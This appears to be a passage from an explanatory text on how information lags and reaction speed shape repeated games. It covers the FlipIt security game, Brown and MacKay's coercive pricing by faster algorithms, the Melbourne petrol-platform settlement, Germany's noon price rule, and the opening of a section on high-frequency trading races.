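So far each player has known exactly what the other did, but sometimes a player has to guess. If a rival offers private discounts, for instance, a seller may see only a drop in its own sales. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) compares three changes to a repeated game: a lower interest rate, shorter intervals between decisions, and a shorter delay before players receive accumulated information. If players can see each other's actions, the three changes are equivalent. If they see only noisy signals, a lower interest rate still helps cooperation, but the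 other two changes make cooperation harder once the rate is low.

Suppose a seller's customers arrive at random, and it averages four sales an hour when its rival keeps to the agreed price but only one when the rival is secretly discounting. Even with an honest rival, 37% of quarter-hours will pass without a sale. A seller that treated each of these as a betrayal would have reason to start a price war about a dozen times in an eight-hour day. If it instead waits until the end of the day and retaliates only if it has made 18 sales or fewer, it will wrongly accuse an honest rival about one day in 200 and hardly ever miss a full day of discounting. This trade-off between speed and accuracy is more serious for armed systems, where mistaken retaliation could start a conflict.

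A fast agent can benefit from collecting information all day and waiting until evening to respond only if its rival cannot follow the sales count. If both sides can see sales as they come in, a rival that sees the 19th sale at lunchtime knows it can discount all afternoon without triggering a response. When the figures arrive only at the end of the day, the rival never knows when discounting is safe, so a slower flow of information can deter it from discounting.

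Information can also be accurate but reach the players at different times. An agent that punishes a defection before the others have heard of it may look like the first to defect. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, avoid this problem by having players wait until everyone has probably received the news. In the simplest case, every signal arrives within $K$ periods, and the players treat the game as $K+1$ separate games played in rotation. If news takes up to six days, what a player does on Monday depends only on what happened on earlier Mondays, and the same holds for the other days.

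Each of these games works as if there were no lag, but its rounds are a week apart, so the players need more patience. With the kettle payoffs, a player must value the next round at least half as much as the current one, which means discounting the future by no more than about 9% a day. Fudenberg and colleagues also prove that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation when there is no limit on the delay and some signals never arrive. Their proof covers two players who receive almost exact signals, and larger groups whose members can send each other messages.

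### Deterring an attacker that nobody sees

A victim cannot retaliate against a defection it never notices, which is a common problem in computer security. An intruder who has stolen a password benefits from hiding the theft. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models such attacks as a game in which a defender and an attacker compete for control of a resource. Either can seize it at any time, for example by resetting the password or stealing it again, and neither learns what the other has done until its own next move. A player's score is the fraction of time it holds the resource minus a penalty proportional to how often it moves.

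Suppose the defender moves at regular intervals, $d$ times per hour. The attacker moves less often, $a$ times per hour, and pays $k$ for each move, measured in hours of control. If neither knows the other's timing, the attacker keeps the resource for half of one of the defender's intervals on average, or $1/(2d)$ hours. Its score is therefore

$$\frac{a}{2d} - ka = a\left(\frac{1}{2d} - k\right),$$

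which is negative whenever $d$ is greater than $1/(2k)$. Moving more often than the defender does not help, because the extra moves then cost more than the extra time is worth. The attacker does best to give up. If a theft costs as much as an hour of control is worth, a defender that resets the password more often than every two hours will drive the attacker out without ever detecting a theft.

An attacker that can find out when the defender last moved is harder to deter. It can strike just after each reset and hold the resource until the next one, so the defender has to move at a rate above $1/k$, or more than once an hour in the example. If each reset also set the defender back by the equivalent of an hour of control, moving that often would cancel out everything it gained. Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that the defender's moves need to take much less effort than the attacker's, and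 they see promise in virtual machines, software copies of a computer that an operator can easily restore to a clean state. A defender that cannot move so often can make its timing unpredictable. If the next reset is always equally likely to come at any moment, the attacker gains nothing from knowing when the last one happened.

The defender in *FlipIt* deters attacks by shortening the time an attacker can benefit from one, not by punishing the attacker. It therefore has to keep paying for resets after the attacker has gone, even though they then seem wasteful. If it stopped to save money, attacking would become worthwhile again, so deterrence requires the attacker to believe that the defender will keep to its schedule.

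## How a faster pricing algorithm raises a rival's prices

A seller that can respond quickly to price cuts can lead a slower rival to charge more, without any agreement between them. In the repeated games above, deterrence worked because each side cared about later profit. Brown and MacKay study a slow firm that considers only its profit up to its next price change, so ordinary collusion is impossible. The fast firm can still influence the slow firm's price because it responds before that change.

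In a 2023 model, the fast firm's only advantage is speed, and prices rise modestly. A 2025 model by the same authors also lets the fast firm commit to a pricing rule for many periods, and prices can roughly double.

### Speed alone

In both models, a period is the time between one of the slow firm's price changes and the next. Both firms set their prices at the start of the period without knowing the other's choice. After a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the period, the fast firm can change its price in response. Its new price applies for the remaining fraction $\alpha$, which measures its speed advantage. For the kettle sellers, $\alpha$ is 3/4.

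In the 2023 model the fast firm always chooses its best reply, the price that earns it the most given what the slow firm charges. Write $R(p)$ for the best reply to a price of $p$, and $\pi(p,q)$ for the profit of a firm that charges $p$ while its rival charges $q$. The slow firm then chooses $p$ to maximise

$$(1-\alpha)\,\pi(p,q) + \alpha\,\pi(p,R(p)).$$

The slow firm takes its rival's price as given in the first term, as it would in ordinary competition, but acts as a leader in the second. When the products are substitutes, the fast firm normally responds to a higher price by raising its own, so the slow firm loses fewer customers when it raises its price than it would if the fast firm's price stayed fixed. The slow firm therefore charges more, and the fast firm raises its price too, but by less.

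Brown and MacKay illustrate this with two firms that have no costs and each sell $1-p+q$ units, where $p$ is the firm's own price and $q$ is its rival's. If they are equally fast, both charge 1 and earn 1. If $\alpha$ is 1/2, the slow firm charges 1.20 and earns 1.08, while the fast firm charges 1.10 and earns 1.21. If the fast firm can reply instantly, the slow firm charges 1.50 and earns 1.13, while the fast firm charges 1.25 and earns 1.56. Both firms gain from the difference in speed, but the fast one gains more because it undercuts a rival that cannot change its price until the next period.

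Neither firm wants to match the other's speed, because equal speeds would return both to a profit of 1. With $\alpha$ at 1/2, one of two equally slow firms would pay up to 21% of its profit to become faster. One of two equally fast firms would pay up to 8% to become slower, even though its rival would gain more from the change. So a retailer may reprice only once a week because being slower than its rival raises its profit.

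### Adding commitment

Speed alone has a limited effect because the slow firm knows the fast one will undercut it. The fast firm would do better if it could promise not to undercut the slow firm as long as the slow firm charges a high price.

The 2025 model makes such a promise possible. The fast firm chooses a rule, and at the start of each later period it still cannot change the rule with probability $\gamma$. If the slow kettle seller reprices hourly and the fast one rewrites its software about once a week, $\gamma$ is 167/168, or about 0.994. The fast firm discounts future profit by a factor of $\beta$ per period. Only the product of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ matters, so Brown and MacKay use $\beta\gamma$ to measure commitment.

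The rule contains a target price for each firm, $f$ for the fast one and $s$ for the slow one. The fast firm starts every period at $f$ and stays there if the slow firm has charged $s$. If the slow firm has charged anything else, the fast firm switches to its best reply. The slow firm goes along if, for every other price $p$,

$$\pi(s,f) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\pi(p,f) + \alpha\,\pi(p,R(p)).$$

The left side is the slower firm's profit from charging the target price. The right side is its profit from deviating, which means undercutting a high price until the fast firm reacts and then facing the punishment for the rest of the period. The fast firm picks the pair of target prices that is best for itself among those that satisfy this condition. Brown and MacKay call the outcome a *coercive equilibrium*.

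In their main example, each firm again has no costs, and sells $1 - 0.75p + 0.5q$ units. Its profit is

$$\pi(p,q) = p\,(1 - 0.75p + 0.5q),$$

and setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives the best reply $R(q) = (2+q)/3$. If both firms choose best replies at the same time, each charges the competitive price of 1.00 and earns 0.75. If they colluded perfectly, each would charge 2.00 and earn 1.

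The table gives the four limiting cases. "Speed" means an instant reply ($\alpha = 1$), and "commitment" means that $\beta\gamma$ is close to 1. In the commitment-only case, the "fast" firm is the one with the rule.

| | Fast firm's price | Slow firm's price | Fast firm's profit | Slow firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| **Commitment only** | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
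| **Speed only** | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| **Both** | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |

With both features, the fast firm earns more than its share of a perfect cartel's profits. It keeps the slow firm's price above the cartel level and its own slightly below, which draws customers to it. Buyers are a little worse off than under a cartel. Their surplus, the value they get beyond what they pay, is 0.97, compared with 1.00 under a cartel and 2.25 at competitive prices.

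### Why the slow firm goes along

Suppose a slow firm charges 2.15 and earns 0.76 while its fast rival charges 1.93. The slow firm's best reply to 1.93 is 1.31, but cutting its price to 1.31 would lower its profit to 0.75, because the fast firm would at once drop its own price to 1.10, the best reply to 1.31. The cut would raise the slow firm's profit to 1.29 if the fast firm's price stayed at 1.93.

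No other deviation does better than the target price. Whatever price $p$ the slow firm tries, the fast firm's price becomes $(2+p)/3$, so the slow firm earns

$$p\left(1 - 0.75p + 0.5\cdot\frac{2+p}{3}\right) = p\left(\frac{4}{3} - \frac{7p}{12}\right).$$

If the slow firm deviates from its target price of 2.15, the most it can earn is 16/21, or about 0.76, by charging $p = 8/7$, or about 1.14. It earns the same profit by charging 2.15. The fast firm has chosen its targets so that the slow firm earns no more by meeting them than by deviating, and the fast firm keeps the rest of the gain.

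The fast firm, not the slow one, has a reason to cheat. Once the slow firm has set a price of 2.15, the fast firm's best reply is 1.38, which would earn it 1.44 instead of 1.21 and leave the slow firm with 0.17. Speed alone therefore achieves little, because without commitment the slow firm would expect that cut and would never charge 2.15.

Commitment alone also fails. The firm with the rule can hold a high price, but it cannot respond to undercutting until the next period, and the slow firm does not care what happens then. The best option for the firm with the rule is to set its price first at 1.14, which the slow firm undercuts at 1.05.

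### When the slower firm earns more

Between these extremes the slower firm sometimes comes out ahead. The next table solves the same example for several speeds, with full commitment throughout.

| Speed advantage $\alpha$ | Fast firm's price | Slow firm's price | Fast firm's profit | Slow firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| **0.2** | 1.44 | 1.39 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
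| **0.4** | 1.59 | 1.61 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| **0.75** | 1.81 | 1.94 | 1.11 | 0.87 |
| **1** | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |

When $\alpha$ is small, the punishment covers only a small part of the period, so the threat is weak and the fast firm has to reward the slow firm for complying. It does this by keeping its own price high, which lets the slow firm charge slightly less and win more customers. As $\alpha$ grows, the threat replaces this reward. The two firms' profits cross when $\alpha$ is just under 0.4, and the slow firm's profit then falls back towards 0.76.

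When commitment is strong, increasing the speed advantage from 0 to just 0.2 raises the slow firm's price by about a third. At 3/4, the kettle sellers' value, both firms' prices are 80% to 95% above the competitive level. Brown and MacKay find that even when commitment is incomplete, with $\beta\gamma$ at only 0.5, a sufficiently fast firm can earn more than its collusive share.

By these figures, a slow firm that buys faster software earns more by catching up partway than by catching up completely. Against a rival that replies instantly, it earns 0.76. Catching up completely would raise that only to 0.82, because the rival would still have its commitment, while catching up until $\alpha$ is about a third would raise it to 0.95. The fast firm wants a larger $\alpha$, since its own profit always rises with $\alpha$, and Brown and MacKay mention a possible arms race.

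### A rival that learns by trial and error

So far the slow firm has understood the rule it faces. Many sellers don't, and some may not know that a competitor is reacting to them. Brown and MacKay therefore consider a slow firm that looks only at its own prices and profits. It compares its last two periods, then raises its price further if the higher price earned more and cuts it if the lower price did. The size of the step depends on how much the price change affected profit. If two firms both learned this way and set their prices at the same time, they would end up at the competitive price.

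The fast firm can use a simpler rule against this rival, charging a fixed fraction of the slow firm's price. If the fast firm can reply instantly, the best fraction in the example is 12/13. Suppose the slow firm tries a price of 1.00 and then 1.10. The fast firm's price rises from 0.92 to 1.02, and the slow firm's profit rises from 0.71 to 0.75, so the slow firm concludes that it should charge more. If the fast firm had kept its price at 1.00, the same experiment would have lowered the slow firm's profit from 0.75 to 0.74.

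In general, a slow firm that charges $p$ earns

$$p\left(1 - 0.75p + 0.5\cdot\frac{12p}{13}\right) = p\left(1 - \frac{15p}{52}\right),$$

which is largest at $p = 26/15$, or 1.73. The slow firm climbs to that price and stops, with the fast firm at 1.60. The slow firm then earns 0.87 and the fast firm 1.07. To the slow firm, its customers simply seem less sensitive to price than they would be if its rival's price stood still. It has correctly found the price that earns it the most, given how its rival responds.

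In a simulation with $\alpha$ at 0.7 and a starting price below the competitive level, the slow firm's price finished climbing in about 20 periods, which is less than a day for a kettle seller that reprices hourly. With a well-chosen step size, the climb took fewer than ten periods on average. When Brown and MacKay added random changes in demand, individual price paths became erratic, but average prices still converged to the same levels. By comparison, some self-learning pricing programs that other economists have studied need hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle.

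The fast firm cannot use the simpler rule to push the slow firm's price above the collusive level, but the rule looks more innocent. A competition authority that found the rule with two targets and a punishment would have reason to question it, whereas "8% below the competitor" is an ordinary instruction for pricing software.

Brown and MacKay prove convergence only for linear demand and sufficiently small steps. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Simple Rule-Based Pricing*, study a simple rule competing with a reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and error from the profits its prices bring. They also find that the rule can lead the learner to cooperate, but that prices cycle when the products are very similar. In Brown and MacKay's main model, by contrast, coercion raises prices more when the products are closer substitutes. The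 two findings are hard to compare because the learners differ, but they leave some doubt about what happens to prices when two shops sell identical products.

### Patient rivals, other punishments and more competitors

The result still holds if the slow firm cares about later profit. Its current price does not affect which rule it will face next period, so maximising current profit is still an equilibrium strategy. But there are now other equilibria, because two patient firms can also collude in the ordinary way.

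The choice of punishment makes more difference. If the fast firm threatens to charge nothing instead of its best reply, it can push the slow firm's price even higher. Price matching is a milder threat, but it can still lead to the collusive price. If the fast firm instantly matches any price, the slow firm knows that both will always charge the same, so in the example it earns $p(1-0.25p)$. This is largest at the collusive price of 2.00. The slow firm chooses that price without being prompted or given a target, and the fast firm doesn't need to commit beyond the current period. Each firm then earns 1, so a fast firm with strong commitment would still prefer the harsher threat, which earns it 1.21.

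Adding competitors weakens coercion only gradually. Brown and MacKay extend the example to one fast firm with several slow rivals, adjusting demand so that the competitive price stays at 1.00. The fast firm has to keep every slow firm from deviating while the slow firms compete with each other. With ten slow rivals, instant replies and full commitment still keep prices 18% above the competitive level on average.

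### A platform that decides who gets the fast tools

Marketplaces control how often many sellers can reprice and what software they can use to do it. Brown and MacKay ask what speed and commitment a marketplace would give one of two sellers if it valued both the sellers' profits, on which it earns commission, and its customers' surplus.

If the platform gives customers at least as much weight as sellers, it allows neither feature, and prices are competitive. If customers count half as much as sellers, it allows a speed advantage of 0.23 and a $\gamma$ of 0.71. If they count a quarter as much, it allows full commitment and a speed advantage slightly above 0.5. A platform that ignores customers limits the speed advantage to about 0.8, because a larger one would raise the slow seller's price above the collusive level and reduce the sellers' total profit.

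A platform that sells its own products has a different incentive. If it cares only about its own profit, it gives itself instant replies and full commitment. If it gives its customers half as much weight as its profit, it still chooses instant replies but gives up nearly all of its commitment, with $\gamma$ at about 0.05. The platform can raise prices this way without coordinating the sellers or talking to them about prices.

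### What the result depends on

The fast firm has to see the slow firm's price soon after it changes, so how quickly it can reprice sets only an upper limit on its speed advantage. Against a rival that reprices weekly, an hourly retailer could have an $\alpha$ of 0.99. But the quickest retailers actually took two or three days to respond, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ of only 0.57 to 0.71. A slow firm could also keep its listed price at the target and send its customers private discount codes, leaving the fast firm no visible price change to react to.

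The example also leaves the slow firm indifferent between pricing at 2.15 and cutting to 1.14, so a small misjudgement about demand could lead it to choose either. A careful fast firm would give the slow firm a clear reason not to cut, for instance by asking for a price slightly below 2.15, and would earn somewhat less than 1.21.

The weakest assumption is probably that the fast firm is committed to its rule. Vendors tell sellers that they can "set it and forget it", and a firm may seldom rewrite its rule, but it usually could. Here, the fast firm would gain 19% by doing so, for as long as the slow firm kept its price at 2.15. The slow firm can check that the rule is still in place only by charging the high price and seeing how the fast firm responds.

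Reputation might also keep the fast firm to its rule. If the slow firm responded to one betrayal by never trusting the fast firm again, the fast firm would earn 1.44 once and 0.82 in every later period, instead of 1.21 each time. It would then keep to the rule if it valued profit in the next period at more than about 37% of the same profit now, as any firm with a rival that reprices hourly surely does. But this requires a slow firm that remembers, unlike the one in the model. If the slow firm did remember, the arrangement would be closer to ordinary collusion, although the fast firm would still take most of the gain.

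### When both sellers use algorithms

If the slow firm buys software as fast as its rival's, the effect on prices depends on whether the two programs follow fixed rules. In the 2023 model, equally fast firms that choose each price afresh return to the competitive price. If both firms instead commit to rules that respond instantly to each other, Brown and MacKay show that simple linear rules can support prices up to the collusive level. They also show that the competitive price cannot be an equilibrium if either firm's rule depends on the other's price.

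Lamba and Zhuk (2022) reach a stronger conclusion in *Pricing with algorithms*. In their model, both sellers' programs react almost instantly, and each seller can rewrite its program at random moments. With only two possible prices, there are four programs: always high, always low, match the rival, or do the opposite. Suppose seller A's program always charges the low price. Seller B does better by choosing to match than by choosing always low. While A's price is low, B earns the same either way, but when A next rewrites its program, A's best choice is to match as well and start high, which keeps both prices high.

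For some payoffs there is another equilibrium, in which the sellers take turns undercutting each other each time one rewrites its program. This cannot happen with the kettle payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma above, and both prices always end up high. With many possible prices, both sellers earn at least the competitive profit, and at least one eventually earns about the monopoly profit or more.

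These results assume that a seller who rewrites its program looks only at the rival's current one. In *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms*, Lamba and Zhuk (2026) let sellers take the whole history into account. If sellers rewrite their programs very rarely, monopoly pricing is still the only outcome. At a realistic rate, such as five times a year, many outcomes become possible, including permanently low prices. Lamba and Zhuk give these other outcomes little weight because they require long, irregular sequences of programs and very specific beliefs about the rival. That is reasonable, but it means high prices are the most plausible outcome in their model, not an inevitable one.

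Unlike coercion, this mechanism needs no speed gap, but both sellers have to use software and neither can rewrite it too often. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) tested what rules people write under similar conditions. Each participant designed a rule on a dashboard modelled on commercial repricing tools. The rule then played 50 periods against another participant's rule, with the two taking turns to change price, and nobody could revise a rule during play. Prices were highest when the dashboard offered a ready-made rule that matched the rival's price. When language models wrote the rules for both sides, reasoning models often chose matching and reached higher prices than people did. Models without reasoning more often chose to undercut, and their prices were low.

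A firm may also gain by making its program learn slowly, because prices then stay high for longer as they fall to the competitive level. In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, this can work if a firm loses more by failing to match a low price than it gains by undercutting a high one, because a fast fall in its own price then speeds up the fall in its rival's. In one such example, a firm does best with a learning rate about 9% below its rival's. With the kettle payoffs, however, undercutting gains 2 and failing to match loses 1, so a firm always does better by learning faster.

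Prices can rise without any threat. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues found pairs of pricing strategies that form an equilibrium with near-monopoly prices, even though neither strategy includes a punishment. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) describes one version, in which one seller commits to a no-regret learning program and the other chooses prices that do approximately as well as possible against it. High prices alone therefore do not show that a faster seller is coercing a slower one. Better evidence would be that the faster seller cuts its price soon after the slower one does and raises it again when the slower one does.

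## What happened in retail markets where sellers differ in speed

The pricing models predict that when one seller becomes slower than its rivals, all sellers charge more, with the slow seller raising its price most and the fast sellers taking most of the extra profit. In 2016 a legal settlement in Melbourne created almost exactly this situation among petrol retailers, although the competition authority had hoped it would lower prices.

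### Coles loses sight of its rivals

BP, Caltex, Coles, Woolworths and 7-Eleven ran most of Melbourne's petrol stations. All five subscribed to a data company called Informed Sources. Each chain sent the company the price at each of its stations every 15 or 30 minutes and in return could see the others' prices. Drivers had no access to the data.

In August 2014 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) took the company and the five chains to court. It alleged that a chain could use the service to propose a price rise, watch the response, and quickly withdraw the proposal if the others did not follow. Under a settlement in December 2015, Coles agreed to leave the platform when its contract ran out in April 2016 and to stay off any similar service for five years, according to the University of Liverpool's *The unwelcome effects of limiting price information sharing among oligopoly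 rivals* (2026).

Informed Sources then sent people out to note down Coles's prices by hand. They visited 75 Coles stations once a day at first, and 98 from June, so the other four chains could still follow most of Coles's prices. Those chains also saw each other's prices as often as before. Coles could have sent its own staff to check nearby competitors or used consumer apps, but the apps had gaps and were often days out of date.

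Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, treat the settlement as a change in the order of moves. In their model, two stations stand at opposite ends of a road, with drivers spread evenly between them. Let $t$ be the cost to a driver of travelling the whole road, and $m$ the slow station's margin, its price minus its cost. If the stations choose prices simultaneously, each takes a margin of $t$. If the slow station has to go first and the fast one replies, the slow station earns

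$$\frac{m(3t - m)}{4t}$$

per driver on the road, which is largest at $m = 3t/2$. The fast station then takes a margin of $5t/4$. The slow station's share of drivers falls from 1/2 to 3/8. Its profit rises by 12.5% and the fast station's by 56%.

To test this, Byrne and colleagues compared daily prices at Melbourne stations from May 2015 to December 2017, before and after Coles left, and subtracted the wholesale price to get each station's margin. Petrol prices in the city move in cycles. Every few weeks the chains raise prices by around 15%, then undercut each other day by day until the margin is almost gone.

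| | Coles | Its rivals |
|---|---|---|
| **Average margin** | Up 5.9 cents a litre | Up 3.4 cents a litre |
| **Margin at the bottom of the cycle** | From about 0 to 5.5 cents | From about 0 to 1.8 cents |
| **Frequency of price cuts** | Much lower | Unchanged |
| **Market share** | Down 33% | Up 45% on average |
| **Daily profit** | Up 4% | Up 38% to 77% |

Margins rose by roughly half, and the retailers together earned about 33 million Australian dollars more a year. All the changes go in the direction the model predicts, and their sizes are fairly close to its predictions.

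The margin figures are the best-supported results because they come from hundreds of thousands of station prices, the change lasted through 2018, and prices in Sydney changed similarly. The study has no untreated city for comparison, but wholesale costs were fairly stable and no big retailers merged. However, Coles's prices diverged from its rivals' in March, some weeks before its contract ended. Byrne and colleagues suggest that the contract may have cut off Coles's access early.

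The market shares are much less certain. They come from a survey that asked 180 people in Melbourne in 2015, and 165 in 2017, where they usually bought petrol. Coles's share of the answers fell from 44% to 30%, but with samples this small the true fall could be from about 5 to 25 percentage points. The 45% gain for rivals is a simple average, and it is high because 7-Eleven and the small independent retailers both roughly doubled their shares from a low base. Caltex lost a little. The rivals' combined share rose from 56% to 70%, a gain of about 26%. The profit figures are less certain than the margins because they depend on these shares and on a model of which stations drivers pass.

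### Was it Coles's ignorance or its rivals' speed?

Byrne and colleagues attribute the price rise to commitment. Once Coles could no longer see rivals' price cuts quickly, it could not respond to them quickly. Its prices stayed the same for days at a time, so rivals could raise theirs and still be cheaper. In the first tenth of a price cycle, the average Coles station cut its price 1.7 times while on the platform and only 0.5 times afterwards. Coles was in much the same position as Schelling's bargainer who cannot receive messages, though a regulator had put it in that position.

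Only Coles's reaction lag had clearly changed. The other four chains were no faster than before, since they saw each other's prices exactly as often and saw Coles's less often. The same events also look like four fast chains taking customers from a slow one, but if the rivals had merely exploited Coles's slower reactions, Coles should have lost money and the rivals would have had little reason to raise their margins.

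Still, Coles gained very little from its commitment. Its profit rose 4%, which is hard to distinguish from no change given how uncertain the market shares are. So commitment probably explains why prices rose, and relative speed why the rivals got nearly all the benefit.

It is also unclear whether Coles meant to commit itself. A retailer that can no longer observe the market might price high out of caution or by mistake, and its rivals would respond as they would to a deliberate commitment. Whether Coles acted on purpose matters a good deal to a firm deciding whether to stop observing the market, though it makes no difference to the rest of the market.

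The two-station model suggests why no chain had left the platform earlier, even if ignorance is profitable. Leaving adds $t/16$ to a firm's profit, but staying when the other firm leaves adds $9t/32$, four and a half times as much, so each firm would prefer that the other leave. The gain from leaving is also small, because drivers switch stations to save very little, which means that $t$ is small.

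### What the chains did when they were equally fast

The ACCC had good reason to worry about the platform, because the big chains had found a way to raise their margins in the years before the case, when they could all watch each other equally closely.

*Negotiating Coordination* (Byrne, 2026) tracks this process using hourly prices. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*, Melbourne's petrol chains were raising prices together every Wednesday at the start of the period. Coles and BP went first, and Woolworths followed some hours later, so it was cheaper in the meantime. The delay in effect rewarded Woolworths for going along with the higher price.

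The chains then disputed the length of that delay. When Woolworths held out for longer, the leaders let the price cycle collapse, in one case selling below wholesale cost for four weeks. Byrne thinks the leaders used these price wars both to punish Woolworths and to signal that two more hours were too many. For about 18 months, the day of the increase varied between Wednesday and the following Monday. The chains eventually settled into a pattern in which the leader raised prices at a few stations, waited for the others to match, and then raised the rest over several days. After about five years, margins were 30% higher than at the start. Staff set these prices rather than software, and they did so without speaking to each other.

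Fast information let firms do this kind of bargaining while losing fewer sales. *Informed Sources and the Role of Platforms for Facilitating Anticompetitive Communication* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two firms that each have one station in the city centre and one in a distant suburb. Both charge $2.00, and one wants both to charge $2.20. If it raises its price in the centre, its rival notices at once, but so do customers. If it raises its price in the suburb, it loses fewer customers, but the rival may not notice for hours, or may pretend not to have noticed. On a platform that reports every station's price within 15 minutes, the firm can raise the suburban price briefly, be sure that the rival has seen it, and lower it again before losing many sales.

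This evidence doesn't prove that the platform caused the 30% rise, because nobody observed the same chains without it. But it does show that putting sellers on an equal footing isn't enough to keep prices competitive. From that higher level, margins rose by about another half once Coles fell behind.

Removing one chain may have failed partly because the chains could still coordinate. In the model in *Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2024), each firm wants prices to rise but does not want to go first. When all firms can see each other's prices, one is willing to start because the others will quickly follow. Little changes if a single firm can no longer see its rivals' prices, because it can start the rise itself, knowing that the others are watching. But if two firms cannot see each other's prices, neither can count on the other to notice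 and follow, and the model predicts that neither will start a rise if going first is costly enough. The Melbourne data support the predictions for the first two cases, but nobody has tried the third.

### Online shops and German petrol stations

The five online retailers in Brown and MacKay's data, which reprice hourly, daily or weekly, also fit the prediction that slower sellers charge more. The price differences between them line up with the differences in their pricing technology. This is weaker evidence than Melbourne's, because no retailer in the data suddenly lost its speed as Coles did, and the retailers presumably differ in other ways too. For example, a shop with low costs might both charge less and invest more in software.

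Evidence from Germany fits this pattern less well. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. No public record shows which stations bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Adoption raised prices and margins, an effect that Byrne and colleagues compare to the coordination they found in Australia. But where two or three stations shared a local market, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software.

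If a difference in speed were enough, a station with software should have gained from facing one without it. One possible reason it did not is that the software created little difference in speed, since a government database already gave every German station its rivals' prices in near real time. The outcome may have depended on how the programs responded to each other, as in the models where both sellers follow fixed rules, rather than on which responded first.

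Margins also depend on whether customers can use the same information. Byrne and colleagues cite a study of Chile in which margins rose after the government began publishing petrol prices, particularly where few drivers looked at them. In Germany, the launch of the public database seems to have lowered margins, especially where many drivers used it.

### Limits on how often prices may change

A government could slow all sellers down if speed causes trouble, but the usual argument for doing so concerns customers rather than competition between fast and slow sellers. Before April 2026, German fuel stations changed their prices more than 20 times a day. The Bundeskartellamt (2025), Germany's cartel office, warned that this made it harder and harder for drivers to compare prices. The research institute DIW Berlin favoured the Austrian approach, in which stations may raise prices only once a day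 but may cut them at any time.

Western Australia has a stricter rule, which lets stations in Perth set only one price a day. The rule equalises speed about as thoroughly as a regulator can, but the chains still coordinated. *Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) describes how the dominant firms spent three years using price leadership and experiments to create focal points, which are prices and days that each firm could expect the others to choose. This raised margins by about 3.5 cents a litre, much the same as the increase for Coles's rivals in Melbourne. Perth's chains coordinated sooner and with less conflict than Melbourne's. Byrne attributes this to the single daily price, which left no hours of delay to bargain over.

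The main objection to such limits is that when a rule fixes when prices may change, sellers know when to expect each other to move, which makes coordination much easier. In Perth, the rule was in force before margins rose, so the evidence does not show that it raised prices. The evidence does show that slow, simultaneous pricing offers little protection against sellers determined to coordinate.

Austria has limited fuel stations to one price increase a day since 2009. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) reviews the Austrian research and finds no clear effect on average prices, though some studies suggest the rule can backfire. Austria also publishes prices only for the cheaper half of stations, so a station has to stay cheap to be listed.

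Germany adopted the rule on 1 April 2026 without that feature. Stations may now raise prices only at noon but can cut them at any time. Jung and colleagues compared margins at about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after the change. Petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, and diesel margins showed no clear change. Prices peaked once a day instead of seven or eight times, and petrol was cheapest between about seven in the morning and noon. Small chains and independents raised their margins by roughly a cent more than the big brands did.

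Such a rise makes sense given how the rule changes reaction lags. A station that cuts its price at two in the afternoon cannot raise it again until noon the next day, but its neighbours can still match the cut within minutes, so cutting becomes riskier. Each station also has a reason to set a high price at noon, because it can lower the price at any time but must wait a day to raise it.

The estimate is shaky because the rule took effect everywhere at once, leaving no unaffected stations for comparison, and because it came a month after the start of the Iran war, which had sharply raised fuel prices. Statistical error alone gives a range of about 3 to 8 cents. The effect was also strongest at the start and then faded. Drivers who switched to filling up in the late morning may have paid less than the averages suggest.

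Later reports do not show the lower prices that supporters hoped for. According to Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*, the government's first review found six to seven price changes a day and steadier prices, but probably not lower ones. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Forderungen nach Abschaffung der 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen* (2026) reports that by December, most participants in an economics ministry roundtable wanted to abolish the rule.

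## Speed races in high-frequency trading

On a stock exchange, a firm whose message arrives a few microseconds (millionths of a second) late can lose the whole profit from a trade, whereas a petrol station that responds to a rival's price cut an hour late loses only some customers. High-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells within tiny fractions of a second, therefore spend heavily to make their messages arrive first.

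### One race, step by step

A market maker is a firm that offers to both buy and sell a share and earns the spread, which is the gap between its two prices. Suppose one offers to buy 1,000 shares at £9.99 and sell 1,000 at £10.01. The price of a related contract then jumps on another exchange, and every trading firm's software calculates that the share is now worth £10.05.

The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer to sell. At almost the same moment, several other firms send buy orders at £10.01, which lapse if not filled immediately. The exchange processes messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If the cancellation arrives first, the other firms get nothing. If a buy order arrives first, its sender gains 4 pence a share, or £40, and the market maker loses the same amount. Every other firm gets a notice that it was too late.

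*Latency arbitrage*, which traders also call sniping, means making a profit by trading against an out-of-date price quote before the trader who posted it can change it.

### Why public news gives one firm a profit

In a high-frequency trading race, a firm can profit at a market maker's expense without secret information. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, attribute this to the exchange's rules. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so even if all the firms see the news at the same instant and have identical equipment, the firm whose message is processed first gets the whole profit.

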